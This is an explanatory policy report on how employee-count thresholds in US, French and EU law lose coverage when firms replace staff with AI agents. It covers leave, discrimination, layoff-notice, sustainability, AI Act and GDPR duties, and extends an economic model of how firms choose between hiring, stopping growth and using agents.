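# Employee-count thresholds in regulation when AI agents replace staff

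## What employee thresholds are and why laws use them

An employee threshold is the number of employees at which a legal duty starts to apply to a firm. Legislators use thresholds to spare small firms some of the rules they impose on large ones. They wrote most current thresholds when firms generally had to hire more people to do more work. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, weaken that link. A firm that uses them can gain customers and revenue while employing fewer people, and a duty that depends on the number of employees may then stop applying to it.

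If a US company with 49 full-time employees at a single site hires one more, the Family and Medical Leave Act will cover it once it has had 50 employees in 20 workweeks of the year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28* (2025), employees who have worked there for 12 months, and for at least 1,250 hours in the last 12 months, can then take up to 12 workweeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a birth, an adoption or a serious illness in the family. The company must maintain their group health insurance during the leave and give them the same or a virtually identical job when they return.

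If the company averages 50 employees over a calendar year, it becomes a large employer for the next year and must report on the health coverage it offers, according to *Determining if an employer is an applicable large employer*, a page from the IRS, the US tax agency. It must also provide affordable insurance to its full-time staff or risk a penalty, according to *A Reference Guide of the Employee Number Thresholds* (2024), an overview by the law firm Jimerson Birr.

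French law attaches other duties to the same threshold of 50 employees. Firms with 11 or more employees must have a staff committee, the *comité social et économique*. At 50, according to the regional labor administration DREETS Centre-Val de Loire, the committee also takes over the roles of the former works council and health and safety committee. Profession Sport & Loisirs Val-d'Oise (2026), a sector association, lists collective redundancies, restructuring and the introduction of new technologies among the matters on which the firm must then consult it. The French government's ordinance on the committees (2017) also requires consultation on measures that affect the size or structure of the workforce. Under these provisions, a firm that plans to hand staff work to AI agents must consult its committee if it has 50 employees, but not if it has 49.

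### Current thresholds

Other duties start at lower or higher numbers. *Coverage of Business/Private Employers*, from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives a minimum of 15 employees for most discrimination complaints and 20 for complaints about age. The U.S. Department of Labor's *A Worker’s Guide to Health Benefits Under COBRA* also gives 20 as the general minimum for COBRA, the federal right to keep job-based health coverage for a limited time after events such as losing a job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Entreprendre Service Public's *Company headcount*, a French government guide for businesses, lists France's main thresholds as 11, 20, 50 and above 200 employees.

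The European Commission's *SME definition* sets a ceiling on firm size. Firms below it count as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which can give them access to support programs and make complying with EU rules less burdensome or cheaper.

| Where | Employees | What depends on the number | How the count works | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 15 | Ban on discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and other traits | At least 20 calendar weeks, this year or last | EEOC |
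| US | 20 | Ban on age discrimination | At least 20 calendar weeks, this year or last | EEOC |
| US | 20 | Temporary continuation of health coverage | Private employers with group health plans | U.S. Department of Labor |
| US | 50 | Family and medical leave | 20 or more workweeks, this year or last, plus 50 employees within 75 miles of the worker's site | U.S. Department of Labor |
| US | 50 | Health insurance and reporting on it | Full-time employees plus equivalents, averaged over the prior year | IRS |
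| US | 100 | 60 days' notice of closings and mass layoffs | Without part-timers, or with them if all staff together work 4,000 hours a week | Code of Federal Regulations |
| France | 50 | Wider role for the staff committee, written internal rules, profit-sharing | Profit-sharing only after five consecutive years at 50 | Entreprendre Service Public, DREETS Centre-Val de Loire |
| EU | Under 250 | Status as an SME | Also turnover up to €50 million or a balance sheet up to €43 million | European Commission |

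Another US duty that applies at 100 employees may soon end, for reasons unrelated to headcounts. Since 1966, private employers with 100 or more employees and federal contractors with 50 or more have had to report their number of workers each year by sex, race, ethnicity and job category. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this report (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). The duty stands unless a final rule ends it, according to a law firm's notice to employers (Foley & Lardner, *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026).

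The EU definition in the table already combines headcount with limits on turnover and balance sheet, but a firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. A firm with 40 staff, €60 million in turnover and a €50 million balance sheet is not an SME because it exceeds both. A firm with 100 staff, €200 million in turnover and a €40 million balance sheet still qualifies. A business that rents AI agents and owns little equipment could easily have figures like the second firm's. The Commission has criticized its own ceiling for a different reason, saying that the "cliff-edge" of new obligations above it discourages growth, and is introducing a category for firms that have just outgrown it.

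### What a headcount stands for

Headcounts do three jobs in these laws, and a single law may rely on more than one of them.

Laws use employee thresholds partly as a proxy for a firm's ability to bear fixed compliance costs. If a yearly report takes $20,000 of legal and clerical work whatever the size of the firm, it costs $2,000 per worker in a firm of ten and $100 per worker in a firm of 200. *Federal regulations affecting small business*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, cites an estimate by the National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby. It estimates that regulation costs manufacturers $50,100 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 workers and $24,800 in larger ones, an especially wide gap compared with other industries. Both organizations campaign against regulation, so the dollar amounts call for caution, but fixed costs would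 be expected to produce a gap in this direction. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act addresses the same concern by directing federal agencies to consider how their rules affect small entities.

Firms pay fixed costs out of revenue, however. Headcount was a fair substitute for revenue as long as firms in the same trade earned roughly similar amounts per worker. A firm with 12 employees and $40 million in sales can easily afford the $20,000 report, but an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees would still excuse it.

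Headcount also stands in for the harm a firm can do, most clearly in the layoff-notice rule. The rule's stated purpose is to protect "workers, their families and communities", and the employer has to notify the state and local government as well as the staff. It covers a plant closing only if at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site within 30 days. A mass layoff must meet the same minimum and include at least a third of the site's staff, unless at least 500 people lose their jobs. A town can absorb ten new job seekers more easily than 500, so the number of employees is close to a direct measure of this harm. It is a much cruder measure of harm to customers or the public, because using it assumes that a firm reaches people through its staff. A lender with 20 employees whose agents decide two million loan applications a year can do as much damage as a bank with thousands of clerks.

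Finally, an employee threshold can count the people whom a duty protects. Family leave is an example, and its count is local. A worker at a ten-person branch has no right to leave if the firm has fewer than 50 employees within 75 miles, even if it employs 5,000 elsewhere. A likely reason is that the firm needs colleagues nearby to cover for the absent worker. If so, the local count also measures the firm's ability to cope. Counting protected people cannot by itself justify a cut-off, because someone in a firm of eight can suffer discrimination as easily as someone in a firm of 80. The EEOC notes that the Equal Pay Act covers virtually all employers. A minimum of 15 or 20 employees makes sense only as a compromise between protecting workers and sparing the smallest employers.

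### Why payrolls were convenient

Employers already keep payroll records, and a court can read them quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Walters v. Metropolitan Educational Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) shows how much this matters. Darlene Walters worked for an encyclopedia distributor, which fired her soon after she filed a discrimination charge. The company argued that it was too small for the law to cover. It had between 15 and 17 people on its payroll for most of 1990, but two part-timers were usually off one working day a week, so it paid at least 15 people for every working day in only nine weeks.

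The Court ruled unanimously for Walters and counted everyone with whom the company had an employment relationship on a given day. Under this "payroll method", a judge needs to know only whether and when each person started or left during the year. To apply the company's preferred method, the parties had spent ten months going through timecards, work diaries and leave records. For 15 employees over two years, that method meant checking 7,800 daily work histories. The Court conceded that neither method could be "an entirely accurate measure of the size of a business", but chose the one that was easy to apply and fitted the statute's wording.

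The ruling also established that only individuals who have an employment relationship with the firm count. An AI agent has no such relationship, so AI agents don't count toward the 15-employee threshold.

Even with good records, a company can be below the threshold in one law and above it in another that uses the same number. The IRS gives the example of a company with 40 full-time employees and 15 part-timers who each work 60 hours a month. It converts the part-timers into full-time equivalents (FTE) by dividing their total monthly hours by 120, the figure it uses for one full-time job. Their 900 hours make 7.5 FTE, which brings the company's total to 47.5. This rounds down to 47, below the threshold of 50, so the health insurance requirement does not apply. Five more such part-timers would bring the total to exactly 50. For family leave, the Department of Labor uses the payroll method,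 which counts each part-timer as one employee, so the same company has 55 employees and is above the threshold.

Workers are also hard to hide, because their wages leave tax and social security records and they can go to court, as Walters did. In France, Urssaf, the body that collects social contributions, calculates firms' headcounts itself from their payroll filings. But legislators had other measures available. Jimerson Birr points out that US minimum wage law covers firms with at least two employees and $500,000 in annual sales, and that union law uses minimum business volumes that vary by industry.

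### Notches, bunching, avoidance and evasion

A threshold usually creates a notch, meaning that a firm's total cost jumps when it crosses the threshold. Suppose the duties that begin at 50 employees cost $20,000 a year, and each extra worker adds $5,000 to profit until the firm reaches the size it would choose without the duties. A firm that would otherwise grow to 51 would earn $10,000 from the two workers beyond 49 but pay $20,000 for the duties, so it does better to stop at 49. A firm that would grow to 53 breaks even, and one that would grow larger earns more by crossing the threshold.

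Many such decisions leave a mark on the distribution of firm sizes. The numbers here are invented:

| Employees | Firms expected without the threshold | Firms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 104 | 104 |
| 48 | 100 | 115 |
| 49 | 96 | 141 |
| 50 | 92 | 62 |
| 51 | 89 | 69 |
| 52 | 86 | 76 |
| 53 | 83 | 83 |

There are 60 more firms with 48 or 49 employees than expected without the threshold, and 60 fewer with 50 to 52. This excess of firms just below a threshold is called bunching. Many firms still have 50 to 52 employees, perhaps because their extra workers bring in more than $5,000 each or because the owners don't know about the duties.

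Some of the 60 extra firms may have been avoiding the duty and others evading it. Avoidance is a lawful change in how a firm operates, made to stay outside a duty, such as turning down orders or buying an AI agent instead of hiring a fiftieth employee. Evasion is ignoring a duty that applies or reporting falsely, such as declaring 49 employees when the firm has 52. The counting rules set the boundary between the two. For example, an owner might split a company of 100 employees into companies of 40 and 60, trying to get the smaller one below 50. But the IRS counts commonly owned firms together, so both remain subject to the health insurance rules, and an owner who ignores those rules after the split is evading them.

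Declared sizes don't show whether firms actually stay below a threshold or only report that they do. France has a well-known peak of firms at 49 employees, which commentators often blame on the duties that begin at 50 and say harms productivity and jobs. When the Institut des politiques publiques (2022), a French research institute, recalculated headcounts from administrative data on all employees, the peak disappeared, so it existed only in the sizes firms declared. The institute suggests that this happens because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and is not public, which allows both honest mistakes and evasion. Either way, the finding weakens the claim that workers are hard to hide, because the declared numbers were wrong even though the state had records of these employees.

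### Two ways in which coverage falls

Coverage is the share of firms, people or economic activity that a duty applies to. AI agents can reduce coverage in two ways, which differ in how to detect and fix the loss.

Suppose a call center with 49 employees has enough extra work for one more. A worker would cost $60,000 a year, and an AI agent that does the same work would cost $70,000, so without a threshold the call center would hire the worker. If the fiftieth employee triggers $20,000 of new legal duties, the worker costs $80,000 and the call center chooses the agent instead. It stays at 49 employees because of the law, so this loss of coverage is law-driven.

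Suppose an accounting firm has 70 employees at one office. AI agents can do the work of 25 of them at half the cost, so the firm shrinks to 45. It would have done the same if no threshold existed, and its managers may never have thought about leave law, but the remaining 45 employees still lose their right to family leave. This loss is cost-driven because the firm reduces headcount to save money, and its duty to provide leave lapses as a side effect.

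To distinguish law-driven losses of coverage from cost-driven ones, a reviewer has to ask what the firm would have done without the threshold. Law-driven losses make firms bunch just below the threshold, at 49 employees, while cost-driven losses shrink firms of all sizes, from 70 employees to 45 or from 60 to 38, with no reason to cluster at 49. Coverage can therefore fall even when the size distribution is smooth. Phasing the duties in gradually, so that the fiftieth employee no longer costs an extra $20,000, could persuade the call center to hire, but it would not bring the accounting firm back under the leave law. To do that, legislators would have to lower the threshold, which would move the notch to a smaller firm size, or measure something other than employees.

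Both causes can act on one firm. Suppose the accounting firm's savings from AI run out at 52 employees, and it then cuts three more jobs to get below 50. Cheaper AI explains 18 of the 21 lost jobs, but the loss of coverage is law-driven, because the firm would have stopped at 52 without the threshold. In France, a firm could also stay exempt for years after growing back above a threshold. According to Entreprendre Service Public, for thresholds that use the social security headcount, duties end in the year a firm falls below the threshold and resume only after five consecutive years above it. A firm that drops to 48 for one year and then returns to 52 would owe them again from its sixth year back above the threshold.

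## Sorting duties by what happens when headcount falls

Two laws with the same employee threshold can fare very differently when firms replace staff with AI agents, because they may protect different people or combine the headcount with other limits. Someone auditing a statute book can take each threshold through four steps:

1. Identify whom the duty protects, and decide whether their need for it shrinks along with the firm's staff.
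2. Write out the conditions under which the full duty applies, and check how headcount combines with any limits on money.
3. Read the counting rules to see who counts, over what period, and whether firms with the same owner count together.
4. Check whether the duty applies all the time or only after an event such as a layoff. If it needs an event, check whether a firm can shrink without causing one.

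### Whom the duty protects

A law's purpose clause usually names the people the law protects. If it doesn't, the auditor can look at who may complain, sue or receive information under the law.

When a firm cuts staff, fewer people need the duties that protect its own workers, but those who remain can lose that protection all at once. The US ban on discrimination by race, sex, religion and other traits applies to firms that have at least 15 employees in at least 20 calendar weeks of the current or previous year. Suppose a travel agency has 18 employees until the end of June 2027, when AI agents take over its bookings and it drops to 13. It had 18 employees for about 26 weeks of 2027, so the ban covers it until the end of 2028. From January 2029, none of the 13 remaining workers has the ban's protection, even though the number who might need it has fallen by only 28%. If the agency then refuses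 one of them a promotion because of her religion, she can't use the federal ban against it, but a state law may still help her.

One could reply that she is no worse off than the staff of any other firm with 13 employees, and that Congress chose to leave those firms out. That reply is weaker if Congress left them out because they couldn't afford to comply, since the agency still has the revenue of a firm with 18 employees and its costs have gone down.

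The ban also protects job applicants, whose number does not necessarily fall when headcount does. If 2,000 people apply for the agency's next vacancy and it screens them with a biased AI tool, the tool can harm far more people than the agency employs. An auditor should therefore not assume that an employment law protects only people on the payroll.

Other duties protect customers, the environment, people whose personal data a firm holds, or people about whom AI systems make decisions. They still need protection when headcount falls, and may need more. A lender that replaces 300 loan officers with AI agents still decides as many applications, but one fault in the agents can now affect every application instead of one officer's share. Employee thresholds in these duties deserve the closest scrutiny. Colorado's AI law exempted small employers until the state dropped the exemption.

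### Headcount alone, AND, or OR

Many laws combine an employee threshold with a financial one, often turnover (the EU's usual term for revenue). The use of "and" or "or" between the two thresholds determines whether the law covers a firm that earns a lot with few staff.

| Test | The full duty applies to firms with | A high-revenue firm that falls below the employee threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | Enough employees | Leaves the duty |
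| Headcount AND money | Enough employees and enough revenue | Leaves the duty |
| Headcount OR money | Enough employees or enough revenue | Stays under the duty |

Requiring firms to exceed a revenue threshold as well as a headcount threshold can only exempt more firms from a duty. A firm whose staff shrinks below the headcount threshold is exempt whatever its revenue, so the combined test offers no more protection against falling headcounts than a headcount test alone.

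A statute's wording can hide which test it uses, because some laws define the firms that owe a duty and others define the firms that are exempt. Suppose a law exempts firms that have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. This is an OR test, despite the word "and", because a firm owes the full duty if it has at least 750 employees or more than €150 million in turnover. To avoid mistaking it for an AND test, the auditor should rewrite every exemption as a statement of who owes the full duty.

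### An AND test in EU sustainability law

The EU narrowed two sustainability duties in February 2026, and both now depend on a company exceeding an employee limit and a turnover limit. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) requires an EU company to publish a sustainability report only if it has more than 1,000 employees on average and a net turnover above €450 million. The other duty, due diligence, requires companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners. From July 2029 it will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million.

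For companies from outside the EU, the directive has no employee threshold. Compare an EU retailer that has 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover with a non-EU retailer that earns €2 billion a year in the EU:

| Duty | EU retailer with 900 employees | Non-EU retailer with any number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability report | No, because it has too few employees | Yes, if it has an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover above €200 million |
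| Due diligence | No, because it has too few employees | Yes, because its EU turnover is above €1.5 billion |

The non-EU retailer would owe both duties even if it had only 90 employees. Its reporting duty is somewhat lighter, since the subsidiary or branch only has to publish a report that the parent company supplies. Only its EU turnover counts toward the thresholds. If that turnover were €1 billion, it would owe the report, for which the threshold is €450 million in each of the last two years, but not due diligence. The EU retailer's worldwide sales count in full, but they make no difference while it has 900 employees.

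A likely reason for the unequal treatment is that sales in the EU measure a foreign company's presence there, while its total staff does not. The EU evidently thinks it can impose these duties without counting employees, and it does so for some EU companies too. A company that franchises or licenses its business falls under the due diligence rules if it earns more than €75 million in royalties and has more than €275 million in turnover, however few people it employs.

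The European Parliament and Council say they limit sustainability reports to the largest companies because these have the greatest environmental and social impact and can most easily absorb the cost. Both reasons seem to apply to a retailer with €2 billion in turnover and 900 employees. One sound argument for the employee threshold is that turnover exaggerates some companies' ability to pay. A commodity trader that sells €2 billion of goods at a margin of 1% has only €20 million left for staff and other costs. But a small staff is poor evidence of a small impact. The trader still buys €1.98 billion of goods a year, and due diligence is meant to find harm at suppliers as well.

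AI makes the employee threshold matter more. A company with €450,000 in turnover per employee reaches both reporting thresholds at the same size, because 1,000 employees bring in €450 million. If AI agents raise its turnover per employee to €2 million, it can grow to €2 billion in turnover, more than four times the turnover threshold, before it has more than 1,000 employees and must report. For due diligence, the employee threshold becomes the harder one to reach at a lower level, above €300,000 in turnover per employee.

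The directive requires the Commission to review the reporting limits at least every five years to correct for inflation. This keeps the turnover limit from losing its real value, but the directive does not similarly adjust the employee limit for rising output per worker. By April 2031, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the reporting duty. That report must look in particular at large companies below both limits, but the directive does not single out companies with high turnover and few employees.

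The EU retailer with 900 employees also gains a right meant to protect small suppliers from large customers. A company preparing its sustainability report often asks its suppliers and customers for data. Businesses with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to give more than a voluntary reporting standard contains, and any contract term that requires more does not bind them. The test uses headcount alone, so the retailer qualifies despite its €2 billion in turnover. A business may declare its own size, and the company asking for data doesn't have to verify the declaration, but it may not rely on one that it knows, or should know, is manifestly wrong.

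### An OR test in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on providers, the firms that develop AI systems and supply them under their own name. The duties are heaviest for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. A system's class depends on what it does, so a small provider of recruitment software is not exempt. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) lightened some duties for small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but are not yet large.

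The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) defines a small mid-cap as a company that is not an SME, has fewer than 750 employees, and has either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The full duties therefore apply to a company that has at least 750 employees or exceeds both financial limits.

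Suppose that three providers of high-risk systems each use AI agents to cut their staff from 800 to 740, and that their finances don't change:

| Provider | Turnover | Balance sheet | Small mid-cap at 740 employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of AI medical devices | €140 million | €200 million | Yes, because its turnover is low enough |
| Seller of recruitment software | €400 million | €100 million | Yes, because its balance sheet is low enough |
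| Seller of credit-scoring software | €400 million | €200 million | No, because both are too high |

The OR test prevents the credit-scoring company from getting lighter duties by cutting staff, but it doesn't prevent the recruitment company from doing so, even though that company's turnover is more than twice the limit. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a Norwegian page on the recommendation, the Commission included the balance sheet because it reflects a business's overall wealth. That makes sense for a manufacturer with factories, but much less for a software company that rents its computing power and offices. The recommendation also allows member states to use headcount as the only criterion in their own policies, and in a state that did so, the credit-scoring company would also qualify for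 lighter duties.

#### What the companies gain

A small mid-cap can submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that certify AI systems must accept. It can also scale its quality management, the internal procedures that keep a system in line with the law, to the size of its organization. Under the regulation, providers must still meet the required "degree of rigour" and level of protection. As the rules are written, job applicants whom the recruitment software rejects should therefore lose little protection.

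The change in fines is easier to measure. For most breaches, the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps the maximum is now the lower of the two. The medical device maker's maximum would fall from €15 million to €4.2 million, and the recruitment company's from €15 million to €12 million. A company that only uses AI systems made by others gains nothing from the simpler documentation, because documentation is the provider's duty, but its maximum fines can also fall.

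SMEs with no partner or linked companies get a further simplification of quality management. A provider that shrinks from 260 employees to 240 and meets one of the SME definition's financial limits could therefore gain more than one that shrinks from 800 to 740.

#### When the lighter duties start

A company whose staff falls below 750 becomes a small mid-cap only after its yearly average has been below 750 for two consecutive accounting years. The European Commission counts staff in annual work units, which are full-time equivalents over a whole year. It counts employees, owner-managers and working partners, but not apprentices, and AI agents are not on the list.

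Suppose the recruitment company cuts its staff from 800 to 740 on 1 July 2027. Its average for 2027 is 770, which is still over the limit. The average is 740 in both 2028 and 2029, so the company becomes a small mid-cap when it closes its 2029 accounts. The rules for high-risk recruitment systems start in December 2027, so the company has to follow them in full for about two years before the lighter duties apply. If it later grows back to 800, it likewise keeps the lighter duties until it has been over the limit for two years in a row.

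The count includes other companies with the same owner. If one company holds a majority of the votes in another, the two are linked, and all of the second company's staff, turnover and assets count. If it holds at least 25% but has no control, the two are partners, and only a matching share counts. Here is how that could affect the recruitment company with its 740 employees:

- It owns 60% of a payroll business with 30 employees. All 30 count, which brings the total to 770, so it gets no relief.
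- A manufacturer with 100 employees owns 30% of it. Thirty of them count, and the total is again 770.
- A venture capital fund owns 30% of it and has no control over it. The fund's staff does not count, and the total stays at 740.
- It had 800 employees and moved 60 of them to a new subsidiary. All 60 still count, so the move achieves nothing.

The linkage rule has a gap when one person owns both companies, because they count as linked through that person only if they do business in the same market or in neighboring ones, such as those of a supplier and its customer.

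The drafting of the AI Act leaves some doubt about whether these rules apply. Its definition of a small mid-cap refers only to point 2 of the Commission's annex, which contains the limits, while the rules on linked companies, averages and the two-year delay are in points 3 to 6. A company could argue that those rules don't apply to it. The argument is probably weak, because nobody can apply the limits without some way of counting, and the regulation's preamble says the definition should correspond to the annex's. Still, a drafter can avoid the dispute by referring to the counting rules as well as the limits.

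### The record-keeping exemption in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep a record of how they process personal data, but exempts those with fewer than 250 employees. A package of amendments would raise that number to 1,000. The negotiators' text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), uses headcount alone, regardless of turnover. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), a Czech news report of 26 November, says that the European Parliament had approved the package but that the Council still had to adopt it formally. Until the change takes effect, auditors should use the existing threshold.

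The record protects the people whose data an organization holds, and their number does not fall when AI agents replace staff. An online shop that goes from 1,100 employees to 950 may still hold data on five million customers. If headcount were the only test, the amended law would excuse the shop from keeping any record of how it processes that data.

Exceptions based on risk limit the loss of duties when headcount falls. The existing exemption does not cover processing that is more than occasional or is likely to create a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The package would narrow these exceptions, but an organization below 1,000 employees would still have to record any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé* (2026) also notes that duties remain for high-risk activities. Records also remain compulsory for the processing that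 obliges an organization to appoint a data protection officer, such as monitoring people regularly on a large scale or handling large amounts of health data as a core activity. A health insurer with 950 employees would still have to record how it uses its customers' medical data, while the online shop could stop recording ordinary orders and deliveries.

These exceptions measure possible harm much more directly than headcount does, and they still work however few people a firm employs. Their weakness is that the firm is the first to judge its own risk. If it wrongly decides that a new AI agent's use of customer data is low-risk, it may keep no record of that use, which would make the mistake harder for a regulator to spot.

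The package also gives small mid-caps a second definition. For most of the laws it amends, the limits are fewer than 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or a €172 million balance sheet. According to První zprávy, the Commission had proposed 750 employees and €150 million, and Parliament and the Council raised the figures. A company with 800 employees and €180 million in turnover would be a small mid-cap under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. The agreed text requires the Commission to list the existing definitions and review the limits within five years, taking account of inflation and economic and market developments. That review could reasonably cover any rise in revenue per employee.

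### Why layoff-notice laws miss gradual shrinking

Some duties begin only when a particular event occurs. An employer above the US layoff-notice rule's 100-employee threshold owes notice only if at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, resignations and retirements do not count as job losses. Leaving a vacancy unfilled does not count either, because nobody has lost a job.

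Suppose a customer-support firm has 200 employees at its only site, and 15% of them leave each year. It buys AI agents to do their work and hires no replacements:

| Year | Employees at the end of the year | Jobs gone since the start | Notices owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 145 | 55 | 0 |
| 3 | 123 | 77 | 0 |
| 4 | 104 | 96 | 0 |
| 5 | 89 | 111 | 0 |

If the firm had dismissed 111 people in one month, it would have owed notice to them and to the state and local government, but it owes no notice for hiring nobody. Dismissing them in a few batches would not necessarily have avoided the notice requirement, because the rule can add together layoffs within 90 days.

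Reducing staff gradually does less harm to employees, since they leave by choice. The town still loses just as many jobs, though, and the people who would have applied for them get no warning. New York has added a question about automation to its layoff-notice form, but only firms that have to file the form must answer it. The French duty to consult the staff committee is more likely to cover a gradual reduction, because it applies whether or not anyone is dismissed.

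By the fifth year, the customer-support firm has also fallen below 100 employees. If it then closes the site and dismisses the remaining 89 employees, it no longer has to give them notice under the federal rule.

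## Predicting a firm's choice between hiring, stopping and using AI

A firm with 49 employees and more work coming in can hire a fiftieth person, turn the work away, or give it to AI agents. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) models the first two options for France, where many legal duties start at 50 employees. The model can also cover the third option if AI agents are added as a second input alongside employees. This version helps to separate firms that stay or fall below 50 employees to avoid the duties from firms that do so because AI would cost less than staff even without them.

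### Hiring or stopping

In the model, people differ in how well they can run a firm. A manager of ability α who employs n workers produces α × f(n). Each extra worker adds less than the one before, because the manager has limited time and attention. Garicano and colleagues use f(n) = n^θ and set θ at 0.8 in their main version, so doubling the workforce raises output by 74%. The manager chooses the number of workers that brings the highest profit:

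- With up to N workers, profit = αf(n) − wn
- With more than N workers, profit = αf(n) − τwn − F

Here w is a worker's yearly wage and N is the largest workforce that is free of the duties, 49 in this case. τ and F represent the cost of the duties. τ works like a tax on labor. At the French estimate of 1.023, a firm with more than 49 workers pays 2.3% more for every worker, including the first 49. F is a cost that doesn't depend on how many workers the firm has. The firm spends this money on meetings, reports and managers' time, so the government receives none of it.

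The model sorts people into four groups, from the least to the most able:

1. **Workers** earn more as employees than they would by running a firm.
2. **Small firms** hire until the last worker adds exactly w to output, and they reach that point before the threshold.
3. **Firms held at N** would employ more people if the duties didn't exist, but the extra profit would not cover the cost of the duties.
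4. **Regulated firms** have managers able enough to make crossing the threshold worthwhile. They stop hiring when the last worker adds τw, so they are smaller than they would be at the same wage without the duties.

The French estimates imply that the first firm to cross the threshold jumps from 49 workers to 59. Without the duties, it would have about 66 at the same wage. Some firms do have 50 to 58 workers, which Garicano and colleagues attribute to measurement error and the cost of hiring many people at once.

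The duties also affect firms that never come near the threshold. They lead larger firms to hire fewer people, which pushes wages down, so small firms can afford to grow.

### Adding AI agents

In the extended model, a firm also uses capital, and k is the number of units it rents. A firm that can choose both inputs freely will employ them in this ratio:

n/k = [rλ / (wτ(1 − λ))]^η

As before, w is the wage, and τ is 1 below the threshold and 1.023 above it. The price of one unit of capital is r, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor in production relative to capital. The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how readily the firm replaces workers with capital, or capital with workers, when prices change. At η = 0, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

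Garicano and colleagues meant k to be ordinary capital. Treating it as AI agents is this report's extension, and nobody has estimated the model that way. The extension fits in one important respect, because a firm can rent agents without adding to its headcount. The formula does not apply to a firm held at 49 workers, which can keep adding agents.

The formula makes it possible to compare the effect of the duties with the effect of cheaper agents:

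| η | Fall in workers per agent when the duties apply | Fall in workers per agent when the price of agents halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 12.8% | 98% |

Garicano and colleagues call an η of 6 unrealistically high for capital, but an agent that can do a person's whole job may be a much closer substitute than a machine. The comparison between the columns holds for any η, because a 2.2% fall in the price of agents always changes the mix as much as all the duties together.

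A firm that uses fewer workers per agent may still employ more workers in total, because cheaper agents lower the cost of production and the firm wants to produce more. The formulas in the online appendix by Garicano and colleagues imply that, at a given wage, cheaper capital reduces a firm's headcount only if η is above 1/(1 − θ), which is 5 when θ is 0.8. In their calibration, capital makes up a quarter of what small firms spend on capital and workers. Leaving the duties aside, halving the price of capital would then take a firm from 70 workers to 140 if η is 1, and to 45 if η is 6.

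The doubling is surely too large as a forecast, because if every firm tried to expand like this, wages would rise and product prices would fall. But the direction is plausible and agrees with Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster*, which reports about 7% higher headcounts at small adopters within a year. Cheap agents can therefore push a growing firm over a threshold. They are more likely to push a firm under one if it can't sell much more, as with a claims office that has a fixed number of claims to process.

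### When the duties change the decision

The duties affect the firm's choice most when agents and workers can do exactly the same jobs, because the firm then takes the cheaper option. Suppose a firm has signed contracts that require the output of 60 workers, and F is zero. If it hires all 60, the duties cost it 2.3% of its wage bill, or 1.38 yearly wages. If it hires 49 people and rents 11 agents, it avoids that cost. It can therefore spend up to 1.38 yearly wages more on the 11 agents than on 11 workers, or 12.5% more per agent. At a yearly wage of €40,000, it would prefer any agent that costs less than about €45,000 a year.

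For a firm that needs the output of n workers, the most it will pay for an agent on top of the wage is 0.023n/(n − 49), as a share of the wage. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the value of F that Garicano and colleagues estimated, which is minus 0.941 yearly wages:

| Output needed, in workers | Agents needed to stay at 49 | Highest extra cost per agent if F = 0 | With the estimated F |
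|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 115% | 21% |
| 60 | 11 | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 51 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 451 | 2.5% | 2.3% |

A large firm saves more by avoiding the duties, but has to spread the saving over many more agents. A negative F is odd because it means part of the burden is a benefit. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the reporting rules may force firms to collect information that helps them organize their staff better. Even with a negative F, crossing the threshold costs a firm of 50 employees about a fifth of a yearly wage.

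If agents cost €39,000, the firm with the contracts would use them for all 60 jobs, even if there were no threshold. If they cost €46,000, it would hire 60 people and accept the duties. The duties change its decision only if agents cost between €40,000 and €45,000. For a firm that needs the output of 100 workers, the upper limit of that range is about €41,800.

A firm that can turn work away has less reason to rent expensive agents. In the model, if a manager would choose 60 workers without the duties, the fiftieth worker's output is worth about 4% more than the wage. If agents cost 10% more than workers, this manager hires 49 workers and rents no agents. The 12.5% in the table applies only when the firm has to deliver the full amount.

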